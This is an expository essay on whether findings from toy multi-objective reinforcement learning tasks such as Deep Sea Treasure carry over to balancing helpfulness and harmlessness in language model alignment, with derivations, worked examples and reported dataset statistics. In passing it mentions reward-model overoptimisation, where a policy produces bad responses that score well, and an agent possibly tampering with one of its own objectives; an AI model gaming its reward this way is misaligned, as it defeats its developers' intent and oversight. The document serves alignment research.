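# What toy multi-objective experiments can and cannot show about trade-offs in language model alignment

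## Toy multi-objective tasks and language model alignment

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. The reward is usually a single number, but in multi-objective reinforcement learning it is a list of numbers, one for each thing the designers want. The system has to trade these objectives off against each other. For example, it may have to balance a walking robot's speed against its electricity use, or a reservoir's water supply against the risk of a flood. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have a similar problem with alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its designers intend. They want a model to be helpful, harmless, honest and concise, but a response that does better on one of these objectives can do worse on another.

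Much of what researchers know about trade-offs between objectives comes from toy tasks, which are small artificial problems whose rewards, and usually best solutions, they know exactly. Researchers develop a method or notice a pattern in a toy task, then expect it to hold for language models. Whether it does depends on the assumptions built into the task, which are easiest to see in the most familiar toy tasks.

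### Deep Sea Treasure

Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced Deep Sea Treasure in 2011, and researchers still use it. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), for example, tests its method on two variants. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten cells wide and eleven deep. The sea floor slopes down to the right, and ten treasures lie along it, with the more valuable ones further away. At each step the submarine moves up, down, left or right and receives a penalty of 1. The episode ends when it reaches a treasure. The same moves always give the same result. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) counts 60 cells that the submarine can reach, so a table holding a value for every move in every cell needs only about 240 entries.

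Each step yields a reward vector of two numbers: time, which is always −1, and treasure, which is 0 until the submarine finds one. Adding these up over the episode gives the outcome. The best route to a treasure is simply the shortest one, as Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, so anyone can solve the task by counting cells across and cells down. With the original treasure values, the whole solution fits in two rows:

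| Treasure value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

Suppose the submarine wanders a little and takes 16 steps to reach the treasure worth 50. Its outcome is (−16, 50). The direct route gives (−14, 50), which is equal on treasure and better on time, so the direct route dominates the wandering one. In general, write V for the outcome of one policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action) and V′ for the outcome of another. V dominates V′ when

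$$V_i \ge V'_i \text{ for every objective } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_i > V'_i \text{ for at least one.}$$

Neither of (−14, 50) and (−19, 124) dominates the other, because the first is faster and the second collects more treasure. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. For policies that do not randomise, it consists of the ten outcomes in the table's columns. Cassimon and colleagues narrowed the search further by proving that any route that bumps into a wall is dominated by the same route without the bump, and that any route that runs out of time is dominated by one that finds a treasure.

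Someone still has to choose a policy from the front. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component of the outcome by a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding to 1, and selects the policy with the highest total. With equal weights, the deepest treasure scores 0.5 × 124 − 0.5 × 19 = 52.5 and the nearest scores 0, so the submarine goes deep. With 0.9 of the weight on time, the deepest treasure scores −4.7 and the nearest −0.8, so it stays near the surface. No weights select any of the eight treasures in between, because this front is concave. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) prefer to compute the front before choosing weights, because fixing the weights in advance leaves engineers guessing at a choice that belongs to the people the system serves.

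Their guide also shows how typical Deep Sea Treasure is. Of the 20 frequently used benchmarks it lists, 19 have two or three objectives. It lists the other, Minecart, as having "more than two", and the version Kanazawa and Gupta use has three (fuel and two kinds of ore). Researchers know the true front for 13 of the 20, and four of those 13 are versions of Deep Sea Treasure. The seven with unknown fronts all involve simulated bodies that run, hop, walk or swim under continuous control.

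Some toy tasks have more objectives, such as Fruit Tree Navigation, which has six and which Kanazawa and Gupta also use. The agent walks down a branching tree, turning left or right at each fork, and collects a reward vector at the end. A tree of depth seven has 128 endpoints. The task's designers chose the rewards so that every endpoint lies on the Pareto front, which means they still set the answer in advance.

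Finding an unknown Pareto front can quickly require a lot of computation. Cassimon and colleagues built a harder version of Deep Sea Treasure that they still call a toy problem. The submarine accelerates and burns fuel, and fuel is a third objective. The task has at most 355,740 combinations of state and action. They could not work out the front by hand, and an exhaustive search took 33 hours on 28 processors and found 26 points. At one of these points, the submarine stays still for 1,000 steps, which is Pareto-optimal because nothing burns less fuel.

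### Alignment with several objectives

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Unlike a toy task with numerical rewards marked on a map, the world provides no predefined reward for a helpful answer, so developers have to build one from human judgements or, increasingly, from other models' judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026) covers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

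Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the version with several objectives in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*. It begins with preference labels. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and marks which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. In their safety experiment, they used 10,000 examples with both kinds of label, which gave them two datasets that differed only in the labels.

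Next comes one reward model per objective: a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developers fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the labeller's choice. Under the usual formula, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning.

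The last step trains the language model against a weighted sum of these scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model as it stood before this training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each response than the base policy did. β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike Deep Sea Treasure, language models need this penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises the reward model's score too far starts producing bad responses that score well (overoptimisation). Lambert describes much of the research as a study of how to use a "KL budget", a limit on how far the new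 policy can move from the base policy.

This problem has an exact solution. Write r for the weighted sum of the rewards. Dividing the whole expression by β lets one fold the reward into the base policy, as a factor of exp(r/β) on each response's probability. After rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1, the quantity to maximise becomes a constant minus the divergence between π and this reweighted base policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the reweighted base policy itself:

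$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling constant.

An invented example shows what the formula does. A user asks how to get into a locked car, and the model has only three responses available: a refusal, a careful answer, and full instructions with no questions asked. With equal weights on the two objectives, the optimal probabilities are:

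| Response | Base probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Careful answer | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.985 |
| Full instructions | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.011 |

The careful answer has the highest weighted sum, 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. With a moderate penalty, the model gives this answer about half the time, and its divergence from the base policy is 0.12. With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives it, and the divergence is 1.11. The weights matter as much as the penalty. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and β still at 0.25, the model gives full instructions 68% of the time.

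Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approach the optimum by training, and they repeat the training with different weights on the objectives if they want a choice of trade-offs. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting set of models an empirical front, which approximates the true one. This account also simplifies current practice. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train a set of specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then distil them into one.

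### The inference and what it assumes

Toy multi-objective tasks and language model alignment look very alike formally. Both have a reward vector, a set of weights and a Pareto front, and many researchers treat them as one subject. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes alignment as vector optimisation, where the goal is to find the Pareto set. It attributes the loss of general ability that can follow safety training to combining competing objectives into one sum. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the field's methods for serving people with different values. Their examples include language models tuned for three properties of a summary, and one system that handles 19 objectives. They concede that most work in their field handles two to four, while a model built on one well-known psychological theory of basic human values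 would need ten.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that an AI that serves people will have many objectives, whether or not anyone designs it that way, because people want many things at once and moral and legal systems have many aims. Their experiment used BreakableBottles, a toy task from research on agents that avoid side effects. An agent that traded off safety and performance flexibly, while counting losses more heavily than gains, solved the task faster than one that first secured a fixed level of safety and only then turned to performance. The researchers expect trade-offs of this kind to be critical when more abstract human objectives conflict.

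Language models are very different from the toy bottle tasks, and Smith and colleagues raise several doubts. More objectives might make an agent harder to predict, the agent might gain by tampering with one of its own objectives, and there is no settled way to put different values on a common scale. One reader asked whether the approach was just single-objective learning with a complicated objective. It is for any fixed way of combining the scores, but a person can still inspect the separate scores or change how they are combined while the system is running.

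The inference, then, is that a method which finds good trade-offs in a toy task will find them in a language model, or that a pattern of trade-offs seen in the one will appear in the other. It is a good inference to the extent that language models share whatever features of the toy task produced the result. Deep Sea Treasure has at least five that might matter:

1. The rewards are the true ones. A treasure worth 50 stays worth 50 however hard an algorithm pursues it. A reward model supplies a proxy reward, and Zhou and colleagues use separate symbols for the true reward and the learned one.
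2. The scores are exact. Two runs along the same route get the same outcome, whereas two labellers shown the same pair of responses can disagree.
3. The objectives are related only through the conflict built into the task. Time and treasure pull apart because the designers put the good treasures far away. Cassimon and colleagues treat conflict as a requirement, on the grounds that two objectives which rise together amount to one. Helpfulness and harmlessness come with no such guarantee about how they are related.
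4. The front is small and fixed. It has ten points, and they are the same ten for every algorithm. What a language model can achieve depends on the base policy, the prompts and the KL budget, and it has no list of answers.
5. Behaviour in one state can change alone. Editing one of the 240 table entries leaves the other 239 as they were. A language model produces all its responses from one set of parameters.

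In small tasks, changing a policy's action in one state while leaving the others alone is so natural that theorems rely on it. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two neighbouring policies on the Pareto front choose different actions in, say, four states, one can get from the first to the second in four moves, each changing the action in a single state, without leaving the front. But there is no obvious way to make a training step on a language model change its behaviour in only one state.

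A mathematical guarantee may not apply to language model alignment even when the problem has the same structure. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a classical guarantee that a player who receives vector payoffs can steer their average payoff towards a target set. Some work on multi-objective alignment has the same structure ("a shared problem shape"), but the guarantee requires a convex target set and exact best responses. Training a neural network on a learned approximation of value meets neither condition.

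### Why researchers use toy tasks anyway

The best argument for toy tasks is that an algorithm's errors can only be measured where the true front is known. Suppose a developer trains a set of language models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and every gain on one objective brings a large loss on the other. The algorithm may have missed better policies, a reward model may be wrong, the labels may have been noisy, or this may be the best the base model can do. The results look much the same in each case, and without the true front the developer has little to distinguish them by. In Deep Sea Treasure the true front is known, so any shortfall must come from the algorithm.

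Researchers can also measure how far a method falls short of the best possible result, which tells them more than whether it lost to another method. Kanazawa and Gupta compared methods on a version of the task with gentler treasure values, using hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of solutions dominates. Their own method recovered the complete front and so reached the maximum hypervolume, 241.73. An earlier method reached 227.89, about 6% less. Hayes and colleagues caution that an algorithm's own estimates of its outcomes can be biased, so even here researchers should run the finished policies and measure what they achieve.

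Sheebaelhamd and colleagues were motivated partly by the common practice of fine-tuning language models on pooled data from many people with different preferences. They took demonstrations from pairs of experts, each pursuing only one objective, and trained a single policy on the combined data in Deep Sea Treasure and two other small tasks. Because they could compute the exact distance to the Pareto front, they could see that adding data eventually stopped reducing it, while policies trained on each expert separately reached the front. They also constructed a task in which the pooled policy falls short on every objective by a third of the highest possible return, even with unlimited data. A team that got a mediocre language model from pooled data would not have this measurement, and might reasonably collect more data.

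## Correlated objectives

Deep Sea Treasure's objectives conflict by design. In a language model, training for helpfulness can raise or lower harmlessness, depending on which answers the base policy tends to give and whether the more helpful ones are also more harmless. This would hold even if developers knew the true rewards exactly and training always reached the optimum. Assuming both for now isolates the effect of correlation.

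### The covariance identity

Suppose developers train a model on one reward, r, and want to know what happens to another reward, r′. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved an exact answer. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. This factor averages 1 under the base policy, because the new probabilities must add to 1. The new average of r′ is therefore the base policy's average of r′ times the factor. Subtracting the old average of r′ leaves a covariance:

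$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

This holds for each prompt separately, whatever the rewards or the model.

The invented request about a locked car illustrates this. Under the base policy, helpfulness averages 0.71 and harmlessness 0.44. Training for helpfulness alone, with β at 0.25, multiplies the probability of a refusal by 0.03, of the careful answer by 0.51 and of full instructions by 1.68. Average harmlessness falls to about 0.13 (0.2 × 1 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.51). This change of −0.31 equals the covariance between harmlessness and the multipliers under the base policy.

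Everything on the right-hand side comes from the base policy, so developers can estimate a side effect before training by sampling responses, scoring them on both rewards and computing the covariance. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, estimates of the gain in the trained reward usually settled within 1,000 responses per prompt. They took longer when β was small, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average. The researchers mainly used r′ for the true reward when r is a proxy, but r′ can equally be a second objective.

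The identity describes the best possible policy, and real training can fall well short of it. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N (sampling N responses and keeping the highest-scoring one) came close to the theoretical limit. They got much worse results from two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

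The identity also shows when a correlation coefficient is enough to predict whether average r′ will rise. If β is large, the exponential is nearly linear in r, and average r′ changes by roughly Cov(r′, r)/β, so it rises when the correlation is positive. If β is small, the exponential puts nearly all its weight on the top-scoring responses, and a positive correlation no longer guarantees a rise. Suppose a model gives a poor answer half the time, a good one 40% of the time and a showy one 10% of the time. Let r score these 0, 1 and 2, and let r′ score them 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between r and r′ is 0.49. With β at 1, training on r raises average r′ from 0.40 to 0.47. With β at 0.25, it cuts average r′ to 0.07, because the model gives the showy answer nearly every time.

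In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) showed that a single small training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, averaged over prompts, under the current policy. Because training changes the policy, the sign of this covariance can flip partway through. This happens in the example with the showy answer. Once the poor answers have gone, only the good answer and the showy one remain, and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

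### The same weights on three fronts

If two rewards are jointly normal, correlation settles everything. Take another invented case, in which two rewards each have a variance of 1 among the base policy's responses and a correlation of c. Training on a weighted sum with weights w shifts the average rewards by Σw/β, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and costs a divergence of wᵀΣw/(2β²). Fixing the KL budget at 2 and solving for β gives the gains:

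$$\Delta = \frac{2\,\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

Training on the first reward alone raises it by 2 and moves the second by 2c. Training on both with equal weights raises each by √(2(1 + c)). The table gives the change in the first reward, then in the second, for three correlations.

| Weight on first reward | c = 0.8 | c = 0 | c = −0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.00, 1.60 | 2.00, 0.00 | 2.00, −1.60 |
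| 0.8 | 1.98, 1.74 | 1.94, 0.49 | 1.97, −1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.94, 1.85 | 1.66, 1.11 | 1.52, −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.90, 1.90 | 1.41, 1.41 | 0.63, 0.63 |

Each front is an arc of an ellipse from (2, 2c) to (2c, 2), where c is the correlation between the rewards. At a correlation of 0.8, the arc is so short that the weights make little difference, and even the worst weighting for the first reward raises it by 1.6. When the rewards are uncorrelated, optimizing only one leaves the other unchanged, and every mixture improves both. At −0.8, the front is long and passes close to the starting point. Moving the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 then more than doubles the first reward's gain and turns the second reward's gain into a loss.

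A developer who puts 20% of the weight on harmlessness might get a large improvement in harmlessness, a small one, or a model much less harmless than the one they started with, depending on how the objectives are correlated. An objective can get worse even when it has a positive weight. At a correlation of −0.8, the second reward falls unless it has more than 44% of the weight, and both rewards improve only if the split is closer than 56 to 44.

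Developers often fix the penalty coefficient β rather than the divergence budget, and the correlation c then also affects how far the model moves from the base policy. With β at 0.5 and equal weights, training raises each reward by 1 + c, or 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2 for the three correlations. The divergence from the base policy happens to take the same three values. When the rewards conflict, their sum varies little between responses, so the training signal is weak and the model stays close to the base policy. Someone comparing these runs might mistakenly attribute the small gains to the algorithm.

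### Correlations in rated and scored responses

The best published figures come from people rating the same response on several attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected ratings from 0 to 4 for 21,362 responses, with at least three people rating each one. They reported how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness, alongside the figures for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer:

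| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

None of these correlations is negative, and correctness is nearly the same objective as helpfulness. If the normal example applied here, training on helpfulness alone with a KL budget of 2 would raise correctness by 1.9 standard deviations and verbosity by 0.1.

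Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation between helpfulness and coherence in HelpSteer2 to better models. Nearly all the responses in that dataset are coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence no longer separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones, and factual accuracy matters more. The correlation between two attributes therefore depends on which responses people rate, as we would expect from the identity.

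These figures pool responses across prompts and across several models, but the identity requires the covariance among one model's responses to one prompt. Pooling can itself create a correlation. If hard questions get answers that are both wrong and unhelpful, correctness and helpfulness will correlate across the dataset even if they are unrelated among the answers to any single question. Errors in the ratings can also distort the figures.

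Correlations between reward models' scores can be quite different from correlations between people's ratings. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so any sum with non-negative weights would reward length. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset. If a score and verbosity both had a variance of 1 and their correlation was 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times verbosity would remove the correlation. HelpSteer2's human raters, by contrast, barely associated length with helpfulness. This comparison is loose because the data differ, but it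 suggests that some of the correlation between learned scores comes from the reward models rather than the objectives.

With more than two rewards, correlation also changes how a given set of weights divides the gains. Suppose a developer weights helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness equally, and helpfulness and correctness are correlated at 0.94 while harmlessness is unrelated to either. With normal rewards and a KL budget of 2, helpfulness and correctness each gain 1.76 and harmlessness gains 0.90. If all three were unrelated, each would gain 1.15. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as double-counting, and notes that negatively correlated rewards can cancel each other's useful variation.

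One remedy is to transform the rewards to be uncorrelated before adding them. Olaleye (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried this while training a small model to use software tools. With three rewards, the average training reward was 3.8% higher than under a method that only normalises each reward separately, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. The transformation can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. In a mathematics task with two nearly identical rewards, it lowered the one with the smaller weight.

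The correlation itself moves during training, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows with two rewards for writing code: whether a program runs, and whether it passes all its tests. A program that passes must also run. If a share p of programs run and a share q pass, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

which rises with q as long as p stays fixed below 1. During one stretch of the experiment, the share that ran levelled off while the share that passed rose from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the measured correlation rose overall. If nine programs in ten ran (an assumed figure), the formula would take the correlation from 0.25 to 0.36. Nobody had changed the objectives. The model had improved, and a correction for correlation calculated at the start would have gone out of date.

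### How prompts create conflict

Positive correlations between correctness, coherence and helpfulness are not very surprising. The pair people worry about is helpfulness and harmlessness. In the classic study of this pair, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on one objective and tested them on the other. The models did much worse than chance, which means they tended to rank answers in the wrong order.

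But the two objectives had different prompts. Crowdworkers tested helpfulness by asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing and answering questions, and harmlessness by trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. On the harmlessness prompts, a compliant answer is usually the harmful one, so a model that has learned to reward compliance will rank the answers wrongly. Reward models trained on both datasets learned to favour help where it was appropriate and a polite refusal where it was not. Larger models did better on both. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) again finds that which specialist model performs better depends on the type of task.

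Ranking the same answers separately for each objective gives a cleaner comparison. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness, while the one that complies in a well-organised way ranks higher for helpfulness. A question about how to bake bread would not create this conflict. Zhou and colleagues also used pairs labelled twice, but only for prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. Their front therefore describes the trade-off on those prompts, and ordinary users might never encounter it.

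Outright reversals may be uncommon even in data collected for alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of both answers in 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, which grew out of the work by Bai and colleagues. In one pair, a refusal to give out a senator's home address is marked as the worse answer because it is less helpful. But the preferred answer was unsafe in only 6.6% of pairs, the rejected answer was safe in 87.2%, and a safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one in 8.0%. These figures imply that both answers were safe in about 85% of pairs and that an unsafe answer was preferred to a safe one in about 2%. The corresponding figures for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, imply that both answers were unsafe in about 82% of pairs. A safe-or-unsafe label misses differences of degree, but the comparisons a model learns from are clearly very different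 in the two datasets.

A single correlation averaged over prompts can hide this. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary, with a correlation of 0.3 between helpfulness and harmlessness, and 5% are harmful, with a correlation of −0.8. As before, the rewards are normal with a variance of 1. Training on helpfulness alone with β = 0.5 raises harmlessness by 0.6 on the ordinary prompts and lowers it by 1.6 on the harmful ones. Average harmlessness rises by 0.49, so the training appears to have made the model safer. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, the same model's average harmlessness would fall by 0.5.

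Experiments that separate prompts by type find different trade-offs. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports that after one method of safety fine-tuning, helpfulness generally rose on benign prompts while harm stayed constant. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model out of its safety training, helpfulness rose and harm fell. The larger models lost helpfulness as harm fell only on openly harmful prompts. An objective's covariance with the combined score can also change sign from prompt to prompt within one benchmark. Lu and Jiang trained a small model on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and found that this covariance was negative for helpfulness on 42% of the training prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below where it started, while the model got better at obeying the constraints in its instructions. On a mathematics benchmark, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance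 for any objective. Accuracy still fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, so the sign of the covariance does not predict every loss.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily on risky prompts and much less on mathematics problems, so ArmoRM uses a small network to set the weights for each prompt. By contrast, a theorem in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the combined attribute scores correlate positively with overall preference, without allowing for differences between prompts. They argue that annotators usually give preferred responses higher combined scores. The assumption seems reasonable on average, but it is least likely to hold for requests like the one about the serial killer.

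### Training on pairs that agree

If conflict between objectives depends on which answers people compare, developers might reduce it by choosing different comparisons. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair of answers consistent if the same answer wins on every objective. They found that in 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the more helpful answer is no more harmless than the other.

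Helpfulness and harmlessness scores in HelpSteer2 disagree in 40% of pairs. The researchers present this as considerable conflict, but unrelated objectives would disagree in 50% of pairs. If the differences in scores were jointly normal, 40% disagreement would correspond to a correlation of about +0.3. On this evidence, the two objectives mildly agree. The harmlessness scores came from a model the researchers had trained for harmlessness, so some of the disagreement may just be scoring error.

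To test the effect of the inconsistent pairs, the researchers first trained a Llama 3 model to be harmless, then trained it for helpfulness on different subsets of a helpfulness dataset. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. They measured how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests, and how often its answers to general requests beat those of the model before either stage of training.

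| Helpfulness training data | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but taught the model little about being helpful. (The paper's appendix names HelpSteer2 as the source of these pairs, but the figures for all pairs match those it gives elsewhere for another dataset, UltraFeedback.)

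Xu and colleagues then built new pairs. For each prompt, they sampled eight more answers, added the original two, kept only the consistent pairs and chose the one with the largest gap in helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, training on these pairs gave a harmless rate of 84.4% and a win rate of 71.1%. The average of the two measures was 77.8, up from 64.4 with the original pairs. Helpfulness was about one point lower than with the original pairs, but the new pairs avoided 28 of the 34 points of harmlessness that the original pairs had lost. Most of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the training pairs, not from the objectives themselves.

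The researchers found a consistent pair for every prompt after adding eight new answers, but this does not show that the objectives hardly conflict, because such a pair would almost always turn up anyway. If two rewards are unrelated, the chance that ten answers contain no consistent pair is 1 in 3.6 million, because one reward would have to rank them in exactly the reverse order of the other. Even at a correlation of −0.8, two rewards rank about a fifth of random pairs the same way.

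A better test is to build new pairs in the same way but without requiring them to agree. Xu and colleagues did this on HelpSteer2. The model reached a harmless rate of 70.0% and a win rate of 69.6% without the requirement, compared with 84.2% and 62.9% with it. Requiring agreement raised harmlessness by about 14 points and lowered helpfulness by about 7, so a real trade-off remained after the avoidable part was gone.

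Correlation within a prompt cannot fully explain that remainder, because the harmless rate is measured on openly harmful requests, while the helpfulness data are mostly general requests. Training on one kind of prompt could change the model's answers to the other because the same network produces both, and it did.

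## Noisy labels and shared reward-model errors

The examples so far used true rewards, but developers of language models see only a reward model's scores, which contain errors. When researchers add noise to a toy task, they usually draw new noise with an average of zero at every step, so an algorithm can average it out by repeating the same action. Repetition does not remove a reward model's errors, because a model that scores a response half a point too high does so every time, and training makes such responses more common.

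### How often labellers agree

Reward-model errors begin with the labels. For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues had over 70 crowdworkers judge answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, covers a much broader range of requests. The table compares both papers' agreement rates with those of Dai and colleagues and Bai and colleagues.

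| Study | What people judged | Whose judgements | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | Crowdworkers | 81.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Helpfulness ranking | Crowdworkers | 62.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | Harmlessness ranking | Crowdworkers | 60.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness alone | Crowdworkers | 69.0% |
| Dai and colleagues | Harmlessness alone | Crowdworkers | 66.5% |
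| Dai and colleagues | One overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Preferred output | Contractors who labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Preferred output | Contractors who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful answer | Researchers against crowdworkers | about 63% |

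Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so some of these rates are not much better than chance. The low agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails is especially striking, because the crowdworkers could already see which answers were marked safe and had to rank those above the unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues got the least agreement when they asked for one overall preference, presumably because each crowdworker had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. This is a good argument for labelling the objectives separately.

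A high agreement rate can also mislead if one label is much more common than the other. In *DisaBench* (2026), people with disabilities judged whether model responses were harmful to disabled people. They agreed on 73% of 525 prompt-response pairs, but most responses were safe, so much of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.31. Calculating kappa for the safe-or-unsafe label in BeaverTails, where 45% of answers were safe, gives about 0.63. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples.

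Some disagreement reflects differences in experience or values rather than mistakes. In *DisaBench*, people tended to rate the kinds of prompt that matched their own disability as most harmful. But the same person can also give different answers at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response only 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when their original preference had been slight.

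We can estimate how accurate the labels are from how often labellers agree, if we assume that one answer in each pair really is better and that labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate. If each is right 75% of the time, two of them will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is close to the agreement rate for the BeaverTails rankings. Agreement of 69% would mean that each is right about 81% of the time.

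The mistakes may also lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.65 between annotators' inconsistency and their average harmfulness ratings. More inconsistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, so pooling the ratings does not simply cancel out their inconsistency.

### From labels to scores

Purely random labelling mistakes would do little damage if data were unlimited. If one response would win 90% of comparisons without mistakes, it leads by 2.2 in the reward model's score. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, it wins 70% and its lead falls to 0.85, but it still scores higher. A reward model can therefore be more reliable than the individual labels it learned from. In Bai and colleagues' study, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although this was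 on only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

Real datasets are finite, and many different reward models fit them about equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models on the same preferences. The 25 reward models of the largest size picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made different choices more than half the time.

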